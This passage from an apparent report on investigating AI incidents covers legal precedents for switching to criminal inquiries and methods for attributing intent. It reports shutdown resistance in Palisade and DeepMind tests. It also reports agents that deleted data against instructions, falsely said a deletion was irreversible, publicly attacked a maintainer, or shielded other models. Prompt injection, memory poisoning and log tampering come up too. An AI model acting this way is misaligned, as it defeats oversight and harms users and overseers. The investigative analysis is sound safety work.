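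None of these aviation rules requires investigators to name a suspect. Investigators can call the authorities because somebody apparently planted a bomb, and leave the police to find out who did it. This matters for AI incidents because attribution is often the hardest part. But the rules do require a human act.

The systems also differ in who decides. ICAO and the EU rely on the investigator in charge, who is at the scene and understands the wreckage. The United States gives the larger decision to the Attorney General, who must consult the safety board's chair but doesn't need the chair's agreement. An Attorney General may be too ready to see crimes, and one who answers to a president may come under political pressure in a prominent case. Requiring consultation is a modest safeguard against both. A safety investigator may be too reluctant to see crimes, since calling in the police will make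 the rest of the job harder.

### Keeping the safety inquiry alive

ICAO's manual directs accident authorities to continue a safety inquiry alongside any judicial investigation and to complete a final report. However, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) reports that some states ended safety inquiries into accidents involving unlawful interference without issuing a final report. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that some states treat criminal investigations as overriding ICAO's Annex 13, and so suspend safety inquiries, restrict access to evidence or delay publication.

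In response, ICAO adopted an amendment to Annex 13 on March 27, 2026, which becomes applicable on November 23, 2028. According to the Commission's description of the draft, the amendment includes a note clarifying that states must complete safety inquiries whether or not anyone acted unlawfully. The earlier guidance was already clear, so the note may not change the behaviour of a government that wants an inquiry to stop.

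The amendment also covers conflicts of interest, including cases where the country responsible for the inquiry is linked to the suspected act. Guidance encourages such a country to delegate the inquiry to another state or a regional body, or to invite outside observers. Delegation is voluntary, which is a serious weakness when the government has something to hide.

An AI developer that investigates its own incident is in much the same position. It may begin as the party with the best technical knowledge and then find that one of its managers is a suspect. It shouldn't then decide whether to call the authorities or whether the safety inquiry continues. A protocol could name an outside body in advance to take over both decisions, which would be better than relying on the developer to give them up voluntarily.

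### Tax: from a warning sign to a firm indication

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates honest mistakes from fraud in stages, which its manual sets out. The first stage begins with first indications, or "badges", of fraud, which are signs that a taxpayer may have acted to deceive or conceal. These signs aren't enough to establish fraud. Firm indications, also called affirmative acts, are deliberate actions to deceive a person entitled to rely on the information, or to hide or camouflage something from them.

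The IRS's *25.1.2 Recognizing and Developing Fraud* (2023), a chapter of that manual, lists dozens of warning signs. They include multiple sets of books, backdated documents, hidden bank accounts, false statements about material facts, attempts to obstruct the audit, and destruction of records, "especially if just after examination was started". Auditors can observe nearly all of these directly and then try to infer the purpose behind them. An AI inquiry could draw up a similar list, replacing altered ledgers with altered logs.

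An auditor who finds signs of fraud must document them and speak to the group manager. If the manager agrees, the auditor contacts a fraud enforcement advisor, a specialist who works with auditors across the agency. If all three think fraud is possible, the case enters "fraud development status". If they disagree, the group manager makes the final decision. The three then agree on a plan for establishing affirmative acts, with a follow-up at least every 60 days. The auditor must follow every lead from the warning signs and try to obtain the taxpayer's explanation for any discrepancy.

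The stage ends when they establish affirmative acts or conclude that the potential for fraud no longer exists. If they establish such acts, the auditor must suspend the audit and immediately notify the manager and the advisor. The advisor recommends a referral to Criminal Investigation, the agency's criminal branch, if the case meets its criteria.

The IRS's *25.1.3 Criminal Referrals* (2023) requires a criminal referral to include the facts that show fraud, the taxpayer's explanation, the estimated criminal tax liability, and the method used to verify income. The referral needs approval from the auditor's manager, the advisor and the advisor's manager. A criminal investigator then meets the auditors within 10 working days, and Criminal Investigation normally accepts or declines the case within 30. It considers factors such as how flagrant the conduct was and whether a prosecution would deter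 others. If it declines, the IRS can still consider a civil fraud penalty.

The requirement to include the taxpayer's explanation is sensible because it makes the accuser record any innocent account. In the invented case, a referral naming the engineer would have to include her claim that a manager told her to skip the review, and whoever read it would probably want to look at the manager.

An IRS legal memorandum concludes that the auditor generally has discretion to decide when a warning sign has become a firm indication. It cites three federal appeals court decisions from the 1990s, including *United States v. Peters*. The courts recognised that a strict rule on when auditors must stop would hinder audits without adding constitutional protection.

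That reasoning is less convincing for a safety inquiry. During fraud development, the taxpayer answers questions in what looks like an ordinary audit while the auditor gathers evidence of fraud. But the taxpayer at least knows that the auditor is checking up on him and can impose penalties. An engineer promised a blame-free interview has a much stronger reason to feel cheated if the interviewer was building a case against her. A high threshold can keep witnesses talking for longer to someone who already suspects them, so it isn't automatically kinder to them.

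The IRS forbids auditors and their managers from seeking advice from Criminal Investigation about a specific case that is still under audit. This makes it harder for criminal investigators to steer a civil audit towards the evidence they want. A safety inquiry could adopt the same rule for informal conversations with prosecutors while keeping the formal duty to report.

### Tweel and the hidden criminal purpose

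*United States v. Tweel*, a 1977 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, is the leading American case on officials who hide a criminal purpose behind a civil inquiry. An IRS revenue agent was examining Nicholas Tweel's taxes at the request of the Justice Department's organised crime section. Tweel's accountant asked whether a "special agent" was involved, which would have signalled a criminal investigation. The revenue agent said no. This was literally true, since the IRS had not assigned one, but it hid the examination's criminal purpose. The accountant handed over the records, and the government used them to prosecute Tweel.

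The court held that the agent had obtained consent by deception, which made the search unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, so the government should not have been able to use the evidence. The court did not require officials to volunteer every suspicion, but their silence could count as deception if they had a duty to speak or if leaving a question unanswered would mislead.

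The current IRS manual sets roughly the same rule. An auditor who suspends an audit for a fraud referral must not tell the taxpayer why. If the taxpayer asks whether a referral is being considered, the auditor may decline to answer, or may explain that firm indications of fraud always require a referral, but must not give a false or deceitful reply.

For an AI inquiry, this is a fairly low legal minimum. *Tweel* restrains government officials, so it may not apply to a company's private safety team unless the team is acting on the government's behalf. An investigator's right to stay silent about a criminal purpose is also hard to reconcile with a promise that the inquiry has no such purpose. If an interviewer has told an engineer that nobody is looking for someone to blame, and that stops being true, the interviewer should tell her before she answers another question.

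### Military: a second board without a trigger

The US Air Force avoids part of the problem by planning for two inquiries after its most serious aircraft accidents. A safety investigation board can promise witnesses confidentiality. A separate accident investigation board then writes a public report and gathers evidence for claims, lawsuits and disciplinary cases. It receives the factual part of the safety board's file but must take its own witness statements.

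A commander convenes the second board because of the accident's severity, whether or not anyone suspects a crime or has found fault. Convening it doesn't mean that the safety board has found a culprit. The trigger is predictable, so witnesses know before their first interview that a second board will have to question them again.

Running two inquiries duplicates work, since both teams interview the same people about the same event, and few AI incidents are as serious as the loss of a military aircraft. But the severity trigger would be easy to adapt. A protocol could require a separate legal inquiry after any incident that killed someone or caused losses above a fixed sum, whatever the apparent cause. This would lead to legal inquiries into some deliberate acts that nobody had yet recognised as deliberate, but not into sabotage that did little damage.

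A military safety board may still find a possible crime itself. In the United States, the board usually pauses and notifies the commander who convened it, who takes legal advice on whether criminal investigators should go first. The procedure varies between the services and is set by each service's current instruction. Unlike in civil aviation, the decision stays within the chain of command. A commander can act quickly but may also be responsible for the unit whose failures are under examination.

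### Health: deliberate harm and evidence of a crime

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) published *A just culture guide* in 2018 to help managers decide how to treat a staff member after a patient safety incident. The first test was whether there was any intention to cause harm. If there was, the manager was to follow the organisation's procedures, which could include suspending the person and contacting the police or a professional regulator. A wider inquiry still had to find out why the organisation had failed to protect patients from that person.

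This last requirement is useful because finding a culprit does not end the safety inquiry. A nurse can poison patients only if she has access to the drugs and nobody notices the deaths. In the invented case, catching the author of the hidden text would not explain why the agent obeyed a web page or why it could reach the backups.

Under the test, local managers decide, since they know the ward and can act the same day. But they may also have an interest in blaming a system failure on one person's deliberate wrongdoing, or in dismissing such wrongdoing as a misunderstanding. England's national health safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, is more independent. Prosecutors can generally obtain its protected material only through narrow statutory exceptions or a High Court order. The court weighs the interests of justice against the harm disclosure could do to future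 inquiries.

The American rules mainly cover when protected information can be released. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that hospitals and other providers prepare for recognised patient safety organisations. A court can release it for a criminal case if, after examining it in private, the court finds that it contains evidence of a criminal act, is material to the case and isn't reasonably available from another source.

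The act also lets someone who holds the material give it directly to the police if it relates to a crime, or to an event the holder reasonably believes to be a crime, and the holder reasonably believes that law enforcement needs it. Disclosure is optional, so a hospital that wants to avoid attention may keep quiet unless another law requires a report. An AI developer with the same discretion would also be tempted to keep quiet, particularly if the suspect were one of its own executives. It would be safer to make notification mandatory for AI, as it is in aviation.

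### Tests for sorting human acts

All these triggers need some way of telling deliberate harm from a mistake. The psychologist James Reason set out an influential sequence of questions in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the consequences? If both, the case looks like sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance?
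3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct?
4. Would a similarly qualified and experienced person have done the same in those circumstances? Reason called this the substitution test.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

Culpability generally decreases with each question. The NHS guide used a similar structure, with a test for deliberate harm followed by tests of health, foresight and substitution.

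The engineer in the invented case meant to issue the access key, but nothing suggests she meant the agent to delete anything. She skipped a review, which counts against her. If her manager told her to skip it, though, another engineer would quite possibly have done the same. The substitution test would then shift attention to the manager, and an investigator who had stopped after the third question would have picked the wrong person. The investigator would next ask whether the manager knew that the agent had deleted files in testing, and whether he wanted the data gone.

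EU law has a test of this sort for aviation occurrence reports, the routine reports that staff file about hazards and near misses. Regulation 376/2014 limits the use of these reports against the staff who file them or are mentioned in them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if the result is foreseeable damage or a serious threat to aviation safety.

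The wilful-misconduct exception covers intent, and the other covers something close to extreme recklessness. Together they cover more conduct than the deliberate-harm test or the American rule on intentional criminal acts. This wider scope seems right in principle, because an executive who releases an agent after watching it destroy data in testing may be as dangerous as a saboteur. But the decision-maker must then judge whether a risk was "obvious", which is very hard to do fairly after everyone has seen what happened.

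### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, the safety scholar discussed earlier, thinks such tests hide the real question, which is who has the authority to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009), he argues that people draw this line rather than find it, using words like "wilful" and "negligent" that themselves need interpretation. A prosecutor, an employer and a panel of fellow pilots can therefore reach three different verdicts on the same landing.

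This is persuasive for negligence and recklessness. To apply Reason's substitution test, somebody has to choose the similar person and describe the circumstances, and either choice can decide the outcome. A panel of engineers might regard a broad access key as normal under deadline, while a prosecutor who had never deployed an agent might think it outrageous.

Dekker's objection is weaker when the evidence of intent is strong. If the engineer had written to a friend that she was going to wipe the retailer's data on Friday, almost any decision-maker would reach the same verdict. His argument therefore supports using triggers that leave less to interpretation and choosing the decision-maker as carefully as the trigger's wording, but it doesn't show that an inquiry should do without a trigger.

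The aviation and tax examples also suggest that no single profession should decide alone when to switch to an adversarial investigation. The American aviation rule involves the safety board's chair, and the IRS requires several people to agree before it makes a referral. Both would be better if the technical experts had to give their reasons in writing, so that a later reviewer could see whether anyone had overruled them.

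### The precedents compared

The table separates the two American aviation rules and the two American health routes, because their deciders differ.

| System | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | Effect on the first inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Unlawful interference | Knowledge or suspicion | Investigator in charge | Continues; security authorities hear at once |
| EU aviation | Unlawful interference, as national law defines it | Knowledge or suspicion | Investigator in charge | May continue, in coordination with the authorities |
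| US aviation: preserving evidence | Possible intentional criminal act | Suspicion | A federal law enforcement agency | Keeps priority; must preserve evidence |
| US aviation: changing the lead | Possible intentional criminal act | Circumstances that "reasonably indicate" it | Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair | May continue, but the FBI has priority |
| US tax | Deliberate acts to deceive | Firm indications | Auditor, managers and fraud advisor refer; Criminal Investigation accepts or declines | Auditor suspends it |
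| US Air Force: legal board | A sufficiently serious accident | No evidence of fault | Commander | Safety board does its own work separately |
| US military: possible crime | Signs of a crime | Varies by service | Commander, with legal advice | Usually pauses |
| NHS guide of 2018 | Intention to cause harm | No fixed standard of proof | Local managers | Wider inquiry continues |
| US patient safety: court release | Evidence of a criminal act | Material to the case and not reasonably available elsewhere | Judge | No automatic effect |
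| US patient safety: voluntary disclosure | A crime or apparent crime | Reasonable belief | Whoever holds the material | No automatic effect |

Every trigger in the table except the Air Force's severity rule depends on investigators being able to infer a human's purpose. The tax rules explicitly treat conduct as evidence of intent. This works fairly well because auditors know a lot about why people hide money. If someone shreds the accounts the day after an audit begins, for example, an auditor can probably guess why.

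When an AI agent does the same thing, investigators may not have the same grounds for guessing its intent. Suppose the retailer's agent had also erased its own activity log. If a taxpayer did this, it would be a textbook badge of fraud. The agent might have been hiding what it did, but it might equally have been clearing disk space, following the hidden text, or carrying out a clean-up instruction that someone at the developer wrote months earlier.

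## Telling apart developer, user and model as the source of intent

When investigators cannot infer an agent's purpose from its conduct, they have to list the explanations that fit the known facts, work out what evidence to expect under each, and look for evidence that would distinguish them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well is of little use, however suspicious it looks. In the invented case of the deleted customer database, the overly broad access key fits both sabotage and haste. A message from the engineer mentioning the agent's previous deletions would be much more useful.

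### What each explanation predicts

The table below applies this method to the invented case. The playbook from AI Investigations pairs each of five standard hypotheses with typical evidence. The table adapts those hypotheses and separates the human suspects.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | An error or missing information just before the deletion, with no steps building towards it | Repeated attempts after the error had cleared, or concealment |
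| Outside attacker | Hidden instructions in something the agent read, and a change of plan soon afterwards | The agent deletes just as often without the hidden text |
| User | Prompts or settings from the retailer that lead to the deletion, and a motive | Clear prompts against deletion that nobody altered |
| Developer's employee | An unexplained change to training data, settings or permissions | Normal review of the change, for a documented reason |
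| Developer as a company | Approval by managers who wanted this behaviour | Managers never heard about it |
| Model's own goal | Several steps towards an outcome nobody requested, concealment, persistence after correction | The steps don't fit together, or a small clarification ends the behaviour |
| Wrong report | Records that contradict the report, such as a human login at the time | The cloud provider's records match the agent's session |

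More than one row can apply to the same incident. An attacker may have intended the harm while a careless engineer made it possible, so investigators should look for evidence of each separately.

Malfunction and the model's own goal are the hardest explanations to tell apart. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misread or lost its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches public sources for real incidents of AI scheming, instructs its automated classifier to assume ordinary error when uncertain. That default is sensible for counting incidents but riskier in an inquiry, where assuming error on the first day could mean that nobody looks for anything else. The study also predicts that ordinary error will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models become more capable.

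### Which records bear on which suspect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the evidence into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts, web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its actions. In the invented case, they show the order in which the agent received the retailer's ban, saw the error message and read the hidden text. Investigators can search them for injected instructions (text that an outsider planted in material the agent would read).

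Finding such text doesn't prove whether or how it worked. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and his co-authors could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They concluded that investigators would need the full logs and the model's reasoning.

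System documentation is the main technical evidence about the developer. It covers the model version, training methods and data, settings, and a log of changes to each. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. A prompt change points to one of the few people with permission to edit the prompt. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. The developer was the source of both behaviours, but only the Grok case involved an instruction to produce particular answers.

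Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, who gave it access, and the state of the tool before and after. It includes the engineer's access key. Records from the cloud provider are especially useful because the agent probably couldn't edit them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, and that attackers who know the reporting rules may design attacks that leave no trace in the reports.

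Their paper draws on 23 experts and adds several items to the list for cases where an attacker may have compromised the agent. Investigators should record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, where outside data came from, who delegated each task, and whose identity the agent used for each tool call. The identity matters because an agent acting with the retailer's login leaves much the same trail as an employee would.

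An attacker can poison an agent's memory long before the harm occurs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which poisoned memory shared between agents looked like misalignment in the model. The survey also warns that responders may blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool was decisive. Both mistakes are easy to make if the record contains only the agent's final action.

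These technical records don't include a person's reasons for acting. Suppose the change log shows that someone added hundreds of examples of database deletion to the training data a month before the incident. Investigators can identify the account that made the change, check whether its owner was using it, and compare the model before and after the change. To learn why the person did it, investigators need emails, review comments and probably an interview.

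### What reruns can show

If someone saved the agent's state from just before the deletion, investigators can restart it in a sealed copy of the retailer's systems and see what it does. A single rerun proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. AI Investigations therefore tells examiners to report findings about a model as rates.

An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), gives an example of replays failing to reproduce an output. A screenshot showed an AI system promising something in seven hours. In 100 replays, the system never answered seven hours; it answered seven days 98 times and "by end of day" twice. The screenshot could still be genuine. If an answer appears in none of *n* runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 3% here. At a rate of one in a thousand, a system answering 10,000 customers a day would make the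 same mistake about ten times a day.

Reruns become much more informative when investigators change one thing at a time. Suppose they run the retailer's agent 200 times in each of four versions of that night and count the runs in which it tries to delete the live database. These figures are invented:

| Version | Attempts in 200 runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
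| Harmless text in place of the hidden instructions | 6 | 3% | 1% to 6% |
| No ban from the retailer | 54 | 27% | 21% to 34% |
| Narrow access key | 58 | 29% | 23% to 36% |

The hidden text made an attempt ten times as likely. If the text never prevented an attempt that would otherwise have happened, it accounts for (30 − 3) / 30, or 90%, of the attempts in the original version (about 77% to 96%, allowing for chance). The attacker's text therefore probably caused the real deletion, although reruns cannot make this certain for one particular night.

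Removing the retailer's ban lowered the rate by three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reruns therefore give little support to the theory that the agent deleted the data to get around the ban. An investigator who read only the agent's working notes might have reached that conclusion, because the agent complained about the ban in them. Narrowing the access key hardly changed how often the agent tried to delete the data, but every attempt failed. The engineer's broad key thus had little to do with why the agent tried, but with a narrower key the retailer would have lost nothing.

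The remaining 3% can be evidence of what the developer knew. If the agent attempts the deletion that often without any attack, a developer that ran the same job 200 times before release would almost certainly have seen it happen at least once. Investigators should ask for the test results and find out who read them.

Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email. Replacing the surveillance material with mundane content reduced the rate to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced it to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers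 removed several factors together. Some factors had a visible effect only after the researchers had removed the stronger ones. An investigator who stopped after a few single changes might have ruled out a real cause.

How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs but landlords in only 11%, and it warned a regulator less often than people with money at stake. This makes a purely ethical motive unlikely. The model cited many motives, and the ethical one was not the most frequent, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. A model's explanation of its actions is therefore another output for investigators to test.

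The wording of an agent's explanation can also lead investigators to overlook the user's role. *XYEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the user made a misleading suggestion. Both models examined more than doubled the rate at which they presented the suggestion as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think". If an agent's notes contain "I think we can clear the backups", investigators should search the earlier prompts for that idea before attributing it to the model.

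Comparing how different models and versions behave in the same situation helps investigators tell whether the model or the situation caused the behavior. If last month's version of the agent never attempts the deletion and this month's does, something the developer changed is probably responsible, and investigators can look for it in the change log. If models from several companies all attempt it, the instructions or the tools are a more likely cause. In the surveillance experiment, DeepSeek v3.2 never gave a warning in the situation where Kimi often did. These comparisons don't show whether a developer wanted the change in behavior it caused.

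Researchers have started to automate this work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour and tries to explain it. According to Anthropic, CHIVE takes 30 responses to each prompt, an investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, and an independent judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. This should be good at finding leads, but 30 runs are too few for a precise finding, since a rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%. A team could follow up the best leads with several hundred runs.

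### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known public test of rival explanations concerns models that avoid being switched off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working.

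In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives figures from Palisade's later paper on 13 models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and in 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

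Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the instructions were the problem. The models had orders to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them finishing, and nobody had said which came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports what happened when the team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

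| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, a participant repeated part of this test with Palisade's code. Before the clarification, o4-mini bypassed shutdown in about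 15% of 100 runs, with an interval of 8% to 22%. After it, o4-mini bypassed shutdown in none of 100 runs.

The team concluded that the resistance pointed to a risk of accidents and was not strong evidence of a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. This conclusion is persuasive but limited. Palisade's researchers had not claimed a survival drive either, and they also thought the models were largely trying to finish the task.

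Critics replied in the comments that the clarification does not remove the worry. Many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is off can't complete anything. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already acting on that reason, and a clear instruction may only outweigh it. On this view, developers would have to anticipate each harmful shortcut and forbid it in the prompt, which they can't do.

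For an investigator's purposes, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that the behaviour served the task and that the wording of the instructions strongly affected it. If the retailer's agent stops deleting data once someone clarifies an instruction, the investigator has found a cause and can ask who wrote the original instruction. The result does not show that the model is harmless when instructions are unclear, as they often are in workplaces. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one task and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, so neither side should generalise much.

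Later work found another source of confusion: a model may not know who is asking it to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and let the agents verify each request by checking a digital signature. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks.

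Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Much of the apparent defiance therefore depended on whether the agent could verify the request. Obeying without verification is also risky, because the request may be fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests that the researchers planted in files, while Qwen obeyed none.

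In the tests built from real developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents cited unfinished work, which doubt about the sender doesn't explain. Others agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so part of the 61% reflects confusion. Biyani and colleagues sorted the agents' stated reasons but caution that these do not establish motivation.

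Their method builds tests from recordings of real developer sessions, and outside judges found these harder to recognise as tests than ones built from benchmarks. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so investigators get better evidence by rerunning the model from the saved state of the incident than by writing a scenario afterwards.

Researchers also have difficulty identifying the cause of related behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, but the behaviour alone was not enough to tell which.

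### What it would mean for a model to intend something

These experiments need a definition of intention that doesn't depend on looking inside a mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their act if they would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome.

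In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis because he will inherit, Sibella's death is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. If we assume that planting the bomb carries a 10% risk of jail, its expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. Doing nothing is worth 0, so he plants it.

If Rufus will die whatever Louis does, doing nothing is worth 100 and planting the bomb is still worth only 80, so Louis would stay at home. He therefore intended Rufus's death. If Sibella will die whatever Louis does, planting the bomb is still worth 80 and doing nothing is still worth 0, so he would plant it anyway. He therefore did not intend her death, although he caused it and may well have foreseen it.

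The simple test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. If either death were already certain, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the test would find that he intended neither. The full definition fixes this by using the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were already settled. Here that set contains both deaths.

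Investigators can run the same test as an experiment by giving an agent the thing it was supposedly trying to achieve and seeing whether it still does the harmful act. Google DeepMind's final version did almost exactly this. The models accepted shutdown every time once they had finished their maths, which suggests that they had resisted earlier in order to finish. In the invented case, investigators could start the agent with the clean-up already complete. If it still deleted the live database, finishing the clean-up could not have been the reason.

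The definition assumes that the agent has known beliefs and preferences and always chooses what it expects to be best. Nobody can write down such preferences for a large language model, and a model that behaves differently from run to run may not have stable ones. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. It also defines intention through the outcomes that give an agent its reason to act, and it shows how to infer intentions from behaviour, including that of language models. An intention inferred this way describes how a system responds to changes in its situation, and a court would need a further argument to treat that as a guilty mind.

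Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intent. Blame depends on how much the act raised the chance of harm compared with an alternative, and it is reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. The calculation can use the probability of harm that the person should have believed. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning. An engineer who never opened the test results would be in a similar position.

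In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law mostly doesn't need to find intentions in machines. They say that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intent could let people escape liability by using AI. They would instead hold the people and companies behind the system to objective standards, such as reasonable care or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its acts.

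An objective standard seems right for deciding who pays, but it won't distinguish an engineer who planned the deletion from one who was careless. An inquiry needs that distinction to decide whether to turn from safety review to adversarial investigation. The model's apparent purpose also matters for prevention. As Aditya and Gerson point out, a coding agent that puts a bug in its own monitoring code may be scheming or merely confused, and the fixes are very different.

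### Two incidents with incomplete answers

Replit's agent wrote that it made its 2025 deletion because it had "panicked". It also wrote, falsely, that nobody could reverse the deletion. The false statement is consistent both with concealment, which would be evidence that the model had a goal of its own, and with a lack of information about how the recovery system worked.

Reruns could help separate these explanations. Investigators could ask the same model, in fresh sessions where it had deleted nothing, whether a user can reverse such a deletion. If it usually gives the same wrong answer, the original statement was probably ignorance. If it answers correctly except when it has just deleted something, concealment becomes much more plausible. Because the agent also fabricated records, investigators would have to rebuild the sequence of events from the database's records and other sources the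 agent couldn't write to.

Replit's part is easier to assess. The freeze on changes was an instruction, and the agent still had the access to break it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. These facts suggest a weak design and give no sign that anyone wanted the loss. Outsiders can't tell whether Replit had seen similar deletions in testing, which would help to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

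In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents, proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched him and published a personal attack on him under its own persona. AI Investigations reports that nobody has reliably identified the person who deployed the agent, and that observers disagree about how far it acted on its own.

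At least four explanations fit. The deployer may have ordered the attack, or may have written a persona file (standing instructions about the agent's character) that made one likely without asking for it. The model may have come up with the attack by itself. Or a human may have written the post and let others blame the agent. An investigator could probably tell which explanation is right from the session logs and the persona file, but these may exist only on an unknown person's computer.

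Investigators could rerun the same model with a similar rejection and a range of personas, and measure how often it retaliates. A high rate with a neutral persona would make it more plausible that the model retaliated without being told to, but reruns would not reveal what this deployer wrote or who they were.

If the agent used a commercial service, the company that supplied the model might hold account records that identify the deployer. A safety inquiry without legal powers could only ask for these records, whereas the police could seek a court order. Investigators may therefore need an adversarial investigation to find out whose intent was behind an act. They could not use one for this purpose if they had to establish the intent before opening it.

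Nobody has measured how often attribution fails. AI Investigations has published three case files on harmful acts by agents, none of which has been formally investigated. In the third, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of an alignment director at Meta despite an instruction not to act and repeated commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the software lost the instruction when it shortened the agent's working memory, but this is the owner's reconstruction and nobody else has examined it.

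## Writing a trigger that works when intent is unclear

Investigators who can't tell whose intent lay behind an incident still have to decide whether to switch to an adversarial investigation. Logs may expire and memories fade if they wait for proof against a named suspect, but engineers will stop talking to them if they switch at every suspicion. A trigger therefore has to specify how much suspicion is enough, including when suspicion falls on several actors at once.

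### How likely intent has to be

An inquiry can switch to an adversarial investigation when nobody meant any harm, which costs money, makes witnesses less candid and damages the reputations of innocent people. It can also remain a safety review when somebody did mean harm, which gives that person time to destroy evidence and perhaps repeat the act. Let F be the loss from a needless switch, M the loss from a missed case, and p the probability that somebody meant harm.

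A switch is a mistake only if there was no intent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying with the safety inquiry is a mistake only if there was intent, so its expected cost is p × M. Switching is the better choice when p × M is at least as large as (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p ≥ F / (F + M)

This derivation is the reference's own and doesn't come from any AI law or policy paper.

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a needless switch. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.10. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That ratio gives a threshold of about 0.91, which suits a conviction. An investigation is much less serious for an innocent suspect, and investigators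 can drop it, so the threshold for opening one should be far lower.

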